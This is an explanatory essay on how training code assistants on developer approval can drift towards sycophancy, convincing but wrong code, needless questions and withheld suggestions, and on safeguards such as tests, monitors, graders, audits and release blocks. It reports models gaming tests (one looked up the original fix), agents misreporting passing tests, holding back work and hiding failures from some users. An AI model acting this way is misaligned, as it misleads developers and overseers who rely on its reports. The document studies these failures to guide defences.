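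Users' preference for sycophancy may have a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic, one more strongly than the other. In a separate test where a user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

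On five-point scales, participants rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Ratings like these would discourage a company from making its model more independent, but would give it little reason to make an already agreeable model more agreeable. However, the instructions also changed the models' tone, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement.

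A company can't assume it would solve the problem by rewarding what users do later instead of how they feel at the moment, because users returned to HH more often. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found something similar in simulated conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. They had a model predict how users would respond to several possible answers, then selected the answer with the best predicted response.

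Selecting only for users' agreement raised predicted return visits by 95% as much as selecting for a balanced mix of 26 behaviours. Selecting for signs of a good relationship with the chatbot, such as agreement and appreciation, also led users to write shorter messages. They expressed less distress, apparently because they were disclosing less. Return visits come later than a thumbs-up and are less subjective, but selecting for agreement could still raise them.

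When Zhu and colleagues used the balanced mix as a reward for RL, the chatbot's average answer grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance. They concluded that a reward that is safe for selecting among a model's answers can still be unsafe for RL, which can push the model towards answers it would not have given before. This suggests that GitHub's use of acceptance to choose between models is less risky than Cursor's use of developers' responses to train them.

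The evidence that people prefer agreement comes mostly from studies of personal advice and opinions. When Bo and colleagues had students debug programs with two chatbots, the students did not rate the more sycophantic one higher. The study was small, but it suggests that people approve of agreement less when they are trying to get something to work.

### Where code differs from chat

Training on user approval can mislead code assistants in the same way it misled chat models. A company rewards responses that users approve of immediately, users can be wrong, and training makes whatever they approved more common. The problem may not be the same size for code, because software provides evidence of failure that a conversation often lacks.

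The clearest difference is that users can check code more easily. No test can show who was right in a quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues note that this kind of sycophancy is hard to verify against any external truth. A developer can run a function and see it crash, even if the assistant praised it. This advantage is smaller with coding agents, because much of their work happens out of sight. A developer who reads only an agent's report that the tests passed is in much the same position as the simulated user who was told that the booking had gone through.

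Many errors in code also show up quickly. An editor can mark a misspelled name within a second, and a test may fail within minutes. Other errors appear only with unusual input or heavy use. Composer usually receives a response within an hour, so a bug that takes a month to appear probably won't affect it. Suppose 10% of an agent's edits contain a bug, and developers notice 60% of those bugs within the hour. The reward can then reflect bugs in 6% of edits. If training turned half of these early bugs into late ones, that figure would fall to 3%, although 10% of edits would still contain a bug.

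Bad advice in chat mainly harms the user, although it can also harm other people, such as the friend who never gets an apology. With bad code, the harm more often falls on people who had no part in the feedback. A reviewer has to work through the change, a colleague has to maintain it, and customers may lose data. The problem is worse for code because the developer can be sincerely satisfied with a suggestion that leaves someone else worse off.

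Even people who are harmed themselves may not give negative feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of the people had been using it for hours every day. The April update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain all of these cases, but they show that continued use can be a very unreliable sign that a product is helping.

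Developers accept or reject code suggestions much more often than chat users react to messages. The average developer in GitHub's early study accepted about 500 Copilot suggestions in four weeks. At one heart per thousand messages, a chatbot would have to send about 500,000 messages to get as many positive responses. Developers respond in some way to almost every suggestion they see, so the data depends less on who feels like giving a rating and when. That should protect code assistants from the bias towards goodbyes and other things that happen to coincide with a rating in chat.

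Plentiful feedback also lets a company update its model more often. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the change in April was abrupt enough for users to notice. Cursor could release a new version of Composer several times a day. If each release made the agent 0.5% less likely to warn about a problem, no single release would look different from the one before, but after a month of four releases a day, warnings would be 45% less common.

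The people giving feedback also differ, since developers have usually learned to judge code, while chatbot users may ask about subjects they know nothing about. But the record of accepts and rejects also includes beginners and people working in an unfamiliar language. A coding agent may be able to identify them from their questions, as the chatbot in the simulated experiment identified the 2%. It could then learn to explain failures to developers who always ask for test results and gloss over them with those who never do. If it hid half its failures from 2% of developers, only 1% of all its failures would be hidden, assuming everyone used it equally.

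No public study appears to have tested whether coding agents learn this. It is less plausible for inline completions, where the model may see little more than the nearby code and has no conversation with the developer. But the model could also use cues other than personal information, such as a project's lack of tests, which is a sign that nobody will run any.

Code assistants' strongest protection may be the other rewards used in their training. Nie and colleagues contrast social chat, where success is subjective, with tasks whose answers a program can check. Composer learns from checkable tasks in its simulated training. Tests counter the pull of user approval better than general judgments of helpfulness do, because a good test will fail a wrong program even if users like it.

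In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had a primary reward that restrained sycophancy, but other changes weakened it, so having such a reward is not enough. Cursor has not disclosed whether Composer's live training includes a reward for correct code. If it doesn't include one, the simulated training gives the model a good starting point and pre-release tests can block a bad version, but neither pushes the model back towards correct code during an update.

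### Are real users harder to fool than a simulation?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic. They accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking than a simulation does, because any part of the system that turns behaviour into a reward may have a flaw. But they argue that real users will expose the hacks, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just receives a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

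That last step relies on the unproven assumption that developers can tell whether they got what they wanted. If they can't, rewards based on whether an edit persists or whether the developer complains don't reflect what developers want.

The known cases support a weaker version of the argument. Composer's extra questions presumably annoyed some developers, yet the reward continued to favour the questions until staff noticed the falling rate of edits and intervened. Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked HH, and the company changed course only after complaints following the full release. Meta's users gave more hearts to the model that kept saying goodbye, and Meta's researchers found the problem by examining its messages. In all three cases, the live feedback did not correct the behaviour by itself. People noticed the problem in real use because they were looking at something other than the reward.

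How careful users need to be depends on how well the assistant could do honestly. Suppose a developer notices a deceptive shortcut with probability q and otherwise accepts the work, while an honest attempt has a probability h of acceptance. If acceptance is the only thing that counts, the shortcut earns more when:

1 − q > h

On a routine task where developers accept honest work 90% of the time, they only have to notice more than 10% of shortcuts for shortcuts to be accepted less often than honest work. On a difficult task where they accept honest work 30% of the time, they have to notice more than 70%. Developers are probably also worse at spotting faults in difficult work, so live feedback offers the least protection on the tasks where shortcuts can raise acceptance the most.

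Cursor's claim is convincing for visible failures. If an agent leaves a page blank, breaks the build or edits the wrong file, the developer will usually notice and object. Developers can also object to problems a simulation may not measure, such as a slow response or a needless question. The reward determines whether these objections change the model, but either way the company has evidence that something went wrong.

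The claim is much weaker for bugs that appear late. By the time the developer finds one, the model has already learned from the original response, and the bug may be hard to trace to a particular edit. Cursor's measure of whether edits persist could help only if it covers a long enough period.

Security flaws are even harder for users to spot, because insecure code can do everything the developer asked. Mousavi and colleagues found that the professional developers they studied rarely recognised such flaws. Developers who don't recognise a flaw have no reason to reject the code or complain, even if they care about security. A simulated task can include an attack that exposes the flaw, so it can catch insecure code that a user would accept.

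The reward can miss problems that an edit causes for the developer's colleagues, even when those problems are obvious to them. For example, an agent might copy the same code into five places instead of creating one shared function. The developer gets a working feature and moves on. The person who later has to change all five copies may not use Cursor, and even if they do, their irritation will appear in a different session. A reviewer's objection could affect the reward if it leads the developer to change or remove the edit, but not if the reviewer approves a change that is too large to read.

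The claim is weaker when developers don't read the code, except for failures that show up when the program runs. If developers accept an agent's changes because its summary sounds right, they are mostly rating the summary. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring clearer feedback, which is plausible for feedback on whether a feature works. But longer tasks also leave more code to read, and a developer who checks only that the feature works will reward all of it.

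## Which safeguards would counter the drift?

A developer's immediate response can't reflect a bug that nobody has found yet, or the trouble an edit causes a colleague a month later. Companies can add evidence of these later problems to the reward. They can also check for drift outside the training process, which helps when the reward itself is at fault.

### Waiting to see what survives

Retention, meaning how much of an accepted suggestion stays in the code, is the easiest signal to collect after acceptance. A suggestion that a developer deletes within minutes was probably not much use, however quickly they accepted it. Trivial lines also count for little when retention is measured in characters, which is why GitHub began using this measure alongside acceptance rate.

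Many faults take longer to appear. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines that people and coding agents had added to 215 open-source projects, for at least five months after each change was merged. With every pull request weighted equally, later commits changed or deleted 34.5% of the lines from people, 24.1% of those from agents that a developer supervises (mainly Copilot and Codex), and 38.0% of those from Devin, a more autonomous agent. Lines that changed did so after a median of about 40 days. Cursor could replace Composer 192 times in that period if it released a new version every five hours. Feedback that old is far from on-policy, so long-term code retention is better suited to comparing models than to live training.

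Developers often change code for reasons other than fixing bugs. Only 36% of the commits that modified agents' code fixed bugs, while 38% improved it or added features. A model given only a file's size and recent history predicted whether someone would modify the file better than a model given the agent's code (AUC 0.78 versus 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training on raw retention would therefore partly reward an assistant for working in files that developers rarely change. Comparing the assistant's code with human code in the same project would remove some of this bias.

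Even then, the answer can depend on the statistical method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers analysed the data in 88 ways. When they compared Devin's code with human code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people modified Devin's code sooner. When they accounted for how one commit can change thousands of lines in a project, only three did. A company that ignored this could wrongly conclude that its assistant was drifting or improving.

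Another option is to train a model to predict how much of the code will survive. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 151,837 pieces of work by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. For only 4% of the pieces, they could measure how much of the code remained in the final version of its pull request. To use the rest, they had another language model look for 24 features, such as skipped tests or a frustrated reply from the user, and trained their model to predict these as well.

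The best version predicted survival with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that predicted whether the pull request was merged. Without the 24 features, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Two other ways of training on survival scored only 0.54 and 0.51, so the advantage of training on survival rather than merging is uncertain. It is clearer that models trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than guessing on either outcome.

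Wang and colleagues also trained a coding model on work whose code had survived in full. It solved 50.4% of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 46.6% before the training and 46.2% after training on randomly chosen work instead. The gain is only 19 tasks and may be due to chance, but it suggests that selecting for survival need not harm correctness. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on such a model's scores alone could lead to reward hacking. Their measure also stops when the pull request is merged, before anyone uses the code.

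### What reverts and reviews can show

A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change broke something. At the company He and colleagues studied, output doubled and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. They estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised the average developer's pull requests by 80% and reverts by 40%, which implies that it lowered the share of reverts by about a fifth. The number of failures may matter more to customers than the share.

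He and colleagues also found that, in the 7 and 14 days after merging a pull request labelled as AI-authored, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The two results are good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures.

Reverts can miss quiet mistakes, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting it. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer from about 39% to 21%. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes.

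The revert rate may barely rise even when quiet bugs become much more common. Suppose 1% of changes fail loudly and developers revert all of them, while another 5% contain a quiet bug and developers revert one in 25 of those. The revert rate is 1.2%. If the share with quiet bugs doubles to 10%, the revert rate rises only to 1.4%.

Decisions about merging are noisy too. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) lists abandoned reviews, duplicate pull requests and unwanted features among the reasons projects rejected agents' work, and none of these means the code was wrong. Approval can also be very quick. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that the median time to merge agents' accepted performance improvements was 0.03 hours, or under two minutes, compared with 2.65 hours for human work. Some developers may have checked the code before opening the pull request, but a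 two-minute merge adds little evidence that the code is correct.

Incidents such as outages and data leaks are the clearest signs of harm, but they make a poor training reward because they are rare and one incident can have several causes. A company could instead turn each incident into a new test.

### Rewarding code that passes tests

Builds and tests pass or fail within minutes, regardless of what the developer noticed. They counter convincing mistakes and code based on a wrong diagnosis, because such code can fail a test even if the developer likes it. In simulated tasks, they also discourage an agent from holding back, since asking a needless question instead of editing the code leaves the tests failing.

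Inline completions are harder to test because the surrounding code is often unfinished. Before release, GitHub therefore inserts suggestions into well-tested projects, builds each project and runs its tests. In October 2025 it listed build and test success among the rewards it planned to refine.

Models can game tests, just as they can game users' judgments. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes reinforcement learning that based rewards on tests for real software issues. The team had removed later commits from the project history and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it, but the model still found shortcuts, such as looking up the original pull request containing the fix.

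The team then added a monitor that checked every command, file and web page the agent used, and penalized suspicious behaviour. After each stage of training, another agent inspected a sample of the work for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Result of attempts | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
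| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total (calculated) | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Without the monitor, about two in five passing solutions involved a flagged shortcut. Adding the monitor lowered the total pass rate by nearly eight percentage points, so a company that looked only at test results would have thought it made the model worse. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the team used the same monitor for training and scoring, so any shortcut it missed counts as a clean pass.

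Code can also be poor even when it passes the tests legitimately. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for that rate, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

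Some rejected patches had poor style or did not follow the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after a review. The result is therefore better evidence of the limits of tests than of what current agents can do.

Failures may appear only when someone builds on the code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a program work under Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one. In a later task that built on the change, 8 of 10 tests failed because the code used names that no longer existed. The agent succeeded at the later task when it built on the human developer's version instead.

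Tests also need checking, especially if an agent wrote them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' performance fixes and found that most of the merged fixes that came with tests had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests couldn't show that the fix worked. The Qwen Team avoids this by keeping a test only if it fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one. Even so, some of its tests checked something unrelated to the task, and others expected a spelling mistake from the original code. The team now uses another model to filter out tasks whose tests don't match their instructions.

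### Using a grader

A grader can judge things that tests usually miss, such as whether a change is readable, useful or larger than necessary. It can also reward the assistant for questioning a mistaken request. In *SWE-RM* (2025), a model trained by RL with a learned grader solved 3 percentage points more tasks on SWE-bench Verified than one trained by RL with tests alone.

Graders have biases that a model can learn to exploit. When the Qwen Team scored web pages from their code and screenshots, its model learned to write longer and longer code to raise the score. A grader that clicked through each page in a browser produced better results, and code length stayed stable. Models can also exploit simple measures of quality. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score.

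An agent can also grade code badly. The Qwen Team found that its grader often read the code without running it, sometimes fixed bugs before giving a score, and explained away failed tests. Better instructions raised the average correlation between its scores and test results from 0.49 to 0.60. Adding more rules lowered it to 0.54, apparently because the grader had trouble following them all.

A grader may also favour work like its own. Epoch AI, a research group, tested recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that, in research tasks, models preferred their own output to better human work. If a company used the same model to write and grade code, training could strengthen habits the model already favoured. A grader from another developer might help, but two models can share a preference, so the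 company would still need to compare the grader's scores with careful human judgments.

Graders can also help a company interpret developers' feedback. The Qwen Team had a model label 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant, recording whether the engineer approved of the assistant's work and, separately, whether that judgment was fair. If an engineer rejected correct work, the feedback would be labelled "negative" and "unreasonable". Companies could use the second label to discount feedback that rewards agreement with a mistake.

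When the team trained the model on the engineers' approval and disapproval, it scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same kind of data. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Developers' reactions therefore contained useful information about correctness. But the published training formula uses only the approval label, so the experiment does not show whether discounting unfair feedback helps. The experiment also used senior engineers' feedback and a fixed dataset, which leaves less room for over-optimization than continuous training on all users.

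### Counting acceptance only above a quality bar

How a company combines these signals matters as much as which signals it uses. If it adds acceptance to a quality score, a high chance of acceptance can outweigh incorrect code. Suppose the score is the probability of acceptance, plus 0.3 if the code passes the tests. A correct suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance then scores 0.6, while a wrong one that fails the tests but has a 70% chance of acceptance scores 0.7.

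One safeguard is to count acceptance only for code that has passed a quality check, so a wrong suggestion that fails the check earns no reward when users accept it. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes a similar method, Posterior-GRPO, which rewards a model for good reasoning only if the resulting code runs correctly.

Let g1 be the chance that correct code passes the check and g0 the chance that wrong code does. The share of suggestions that both pass the check and win acceptance is:

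c·g1·a1 + (1 − c)·g0·a0

In the earlier example (c = 0.6, a1 = 0.5 and a0 = 0.3), the gain from making mistakes more convincing was twice the gain from correctness. If the check passes 95% of correct code and 20% of wrong code, the gain from correctness becomes 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.415, about five times the gain from convincingness, which becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

This depends on the check continuing to catch wrong code. If the model learned to get 60% of its wrong code past the check, the two gains would be 0.295 and 0.24, and most of the advantage would be gone.

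A suggestion that fails the check should also get the same penalty as a rejected one. If it earned 0, the same as showing nothing, training would not discourage the model from making it, much as Composer's training once did not discourage broken tool calls. The check does little to prevent trivial code, since a closing bracket passes every test, so the company also has to reward the amount of useful work.

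*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* shows what can happen without such a bar. Meta trained its chat model on separate sets of prompts for helpfulness, safety and love reactions, each with its own reward. On the prompts for love reactions, an unhelpful answer could get the full reward if people were likely to love it. Meta rewarded helpfulness only on other prompts, where training had to undo what the model had learned from the love reactions.

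### Penalizing silence and limiting change

To stop an assistant from holding back, a company can penalize it for staying silent when a suggestion would have been welcome. Take Cursor's example rewards and add a penalty k whenever the assistant shows nothing but the developer would have accepted its suggestion. Showing a suggestion with a chance p of acceptance earns p − 0.25 on average, and staying silent now earns −kp. The assistant should show the suggestion when:

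p > 0.25 / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the threshold falls from 25% to 12.5%. A fixed penalty therefore has the same effect as setting a lower threshold, and that threshold is the same for a closing bracket and a difficult calculation. If the penalty grew with the time a suggestion could save, the assistant would take more risks on difficult code. For example, with k = 4 for a hard block, the threshold would be 5%.

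The company also has to know whether developers would have accepted the suggestions that the assistant normally withholds. It could show a small random share of these and record the responses. This would annoy some developers, but it would reveal mistakes that don't appear in ordinary logs.

Tests before release can check whether a model stays silent when it should. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a test that replays recorded editing sessions, some of which need a suggestion and some of which call for avoiding a bad one. The test scores the two groups separately, so a model can't do well on both by always staying silent or always suggesting something. Developers can also be interrupted less without retraining the model. The paper reports that dismissals per user fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that developers had ignored.

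A more general safeguard is to penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. This slows all four drifts, but it also slows useful learning. It doesn't always prevent drift, either. When Meta trained a model on love reactions, the model learned to say goodbye despite such a penalty.

One reason may be that a bad habit can require very little movement. In Meta's test, the heavy weight on love reactions raised the share of messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. A change of that size needs a KL divergence of only:

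0.028 · ln(0.028 / 0.0072) + 0.972 · ln(0.972 / 0.9928) ≈ 0.017

By the standard formula, choosing the best of four answers can move a model by up to 0.64, more than 35 times as far. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary improvement would therefore also allow harmful habits to develop. In live training, the company would also have to measure the distance from a fixed older model, because small permitted steps could add up without limit if it measured only from the previous version.

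### Auditing accepted code

No reward can show what it fails to measure, so a company needs some checks that never feed into training. The most direct check is for experts to examine a random sample of accepted code. Ordinary code review can't replace this, because people choose what to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that reviewers typically looked at a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

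The experts should sample rejected suggestions as well. If w is the wrong share of accepted suggestions, v the wrong share of rejected ones and A the acceptance rate, then the rate of false acceptance is:

a0 = A·w / (A·w + (1 − A)·v)

In the running example, A is 42%, w is 29% and v is 48%, which gives an a0 of 30%. An audit of accepted code alone could miss the drift. Suppose a better model gets 80% of its suggestions right, but training has raised a0 from 30% to 50%. The wrong share of accepted suggestions falls from 29% to 20%, even though developers now accept wrong code much more readily.

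Audits take a lot of expert time. To detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of accepted code that is wrong, at the usual statistical standards, experts would have to examine about 3,800 accepted suggestions from each version. At 15 minutes each, that is roughly 960 hours per version. A company could do this a few times a year for important models, but not for every version of a model it updates several times a day.

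Experts miss mistakes too, and may miss more as the mistakes become more convincing. Suppose 10% of accepted code is wrong and experts catch 80% of the mistakes, so they report 8%. If the share of wrong code rises to 12% but they now catch only 65% of the mistakes, they report 7.8%, and the model seems to have improved. To guard against this, the company could plant known bugs in the sample and check how many the experts find, or examine part of the sample much more thoroughly, with new tests and simulated attacks.

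Tests that the company keeps out of training are a cheaper check. If a model's results keep rising on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, it is probably learning to exploit the training tests. Hidden tests lose their value if the company uses them too often. Picking the best of thirty candidates by hidden-test scores each month would favour models that suit those particular tests, so the company needs to replace the tests regularly.

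Hidden tests for code assistants should check more than what the user requested. They could include later tasks that build on the assistant's own code, as in the Python 3 example, and requests in which the user has misdiagnosed the problem. To check for security flaws, the company could run a known attack against the finished program.

### Watching behaviour and blocking releases

Simple counts can reveal some drifts. Cursor caught Composer avoiding edits because staff tracked how often the agent made them, and GitHub tracks how often Copilot shows a completion. A company could also track how often an agent asks questions, warns about a problem or reports that it has failed.

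Counts need a fixed baseline, because a slow decline can look normal from one release to the next. The company could keep a small group of users on an older version for several months and compare each new version with it. It can't judge from the counts whether a change is good, though, since fewer warnings may mean fewer problems. The counts are most useful for deciding what the experts should examine next.

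Someone must also be able to act on a warning. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. In May 2025, it promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. For some models, it planned an early trial with users who volunteered to give direct feedback. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations.

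These commitments address what went wrong in April 2025, but they still let the company decide whether to release. OpenAI did not say how serious a qualitative warning must be to stop a release, and a company will be tempted to overrule a tester's vague feeling when users like the product. A firmer rule would name people who can block a release and require a written reason for overruling them.

The approach also assumes that releases are rare enough for people to test. OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch, but people can't spend days testing each version of a model that changes every five hours. A company with live training could release small updates automatically and require human approval once the model differed by a set amount from the last version people tested.

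For code, the testers need to know the language and the kind of project. GitHub has language experts assess its completion models. It also lets developers compare models side by side in their own work and collects their comments on readability, trust and "taste". Such testers can notice trivial suggestions or needless questions that no test measures, but they are much less likely to notice a security flaw.

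### Helping developers check the code

A company can also help developers judge suggestions better. In the running example, if a clearer interface cut the share of wrong suggestions that developers accept from 30% to 15%, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong code would grow from 20 to 35 percentage points. Developers would let fewer bugs through, and their responses would become a better training signal.

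An interface could show the results of tests that the assistant did not write and can't change, instead of the assistant's report that everything passed. It could also show error messages from failed commands and mark any changed lines that no test has run. This would help most with coding agents, whose mistakes are often in actions that developers never see.

An AI reviewer's comments can point developers to a particular line. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used each comment's location to look at the code and reach their own conclusion. But the accompanying survey did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with more code. The interviews suggest that people with too much to review may be the ones who turn to AI, so the survey can't show whether it helps them.

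Training AI reviewers on user acceptance can make them drift from correctness just as it does code assistants. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 54,000 review comments from coding agents. Developers resolved comments most reliably when they included ready-made code, and were less likely to act on long, complex ones. Incorrect suggestions were among the most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved, so developers do catch some mistakes. But a reviewer trained to get its comments resolved would learn to report problems that have a quick fix and not report difficult ones.

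No public experiment appears to have compared these safeguards in a code assistant trained on acceptance. The ratings below are therefore judgments based on how each safeguard works and on evidence from related settings.

| Safeguard | Wrong code that looks right | Code that is easy to accept | Going along with the developer | Holding back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained characters | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly | Slow, and unnoticed bugs survive |
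| Reverts and incidents | Obvious failures only | No | Obvious failures only | No | Someone must notice and trace the fault |
| Builds and tests | Yes | Little | Partly | Yes, in simulated tasks | Models can game them |
| Graders | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Biases of their own |
| Acceptance only above a quality bar | Yes | Little | Partly | No | Only as good as the check |
| Penalty for silence | No | Little | No | Yes | Can cause more interruptions |
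| Limit on change | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it | Also slows useful learning |
| Expert audits | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only if they cover silence | Expensive, and experts miss mistakes |
| Hidden tests | Yes | Little | Yes, with mistaken requests | Yes | Lose value with repeated use |
| Edit, question and shown rates | No | Little | Little | Yes | Can't tell good changes from bad |
| Power to block a release | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | The company can overrule it |
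| Tools for checking code | Yes | No | Partly | No | Developers may not use them |
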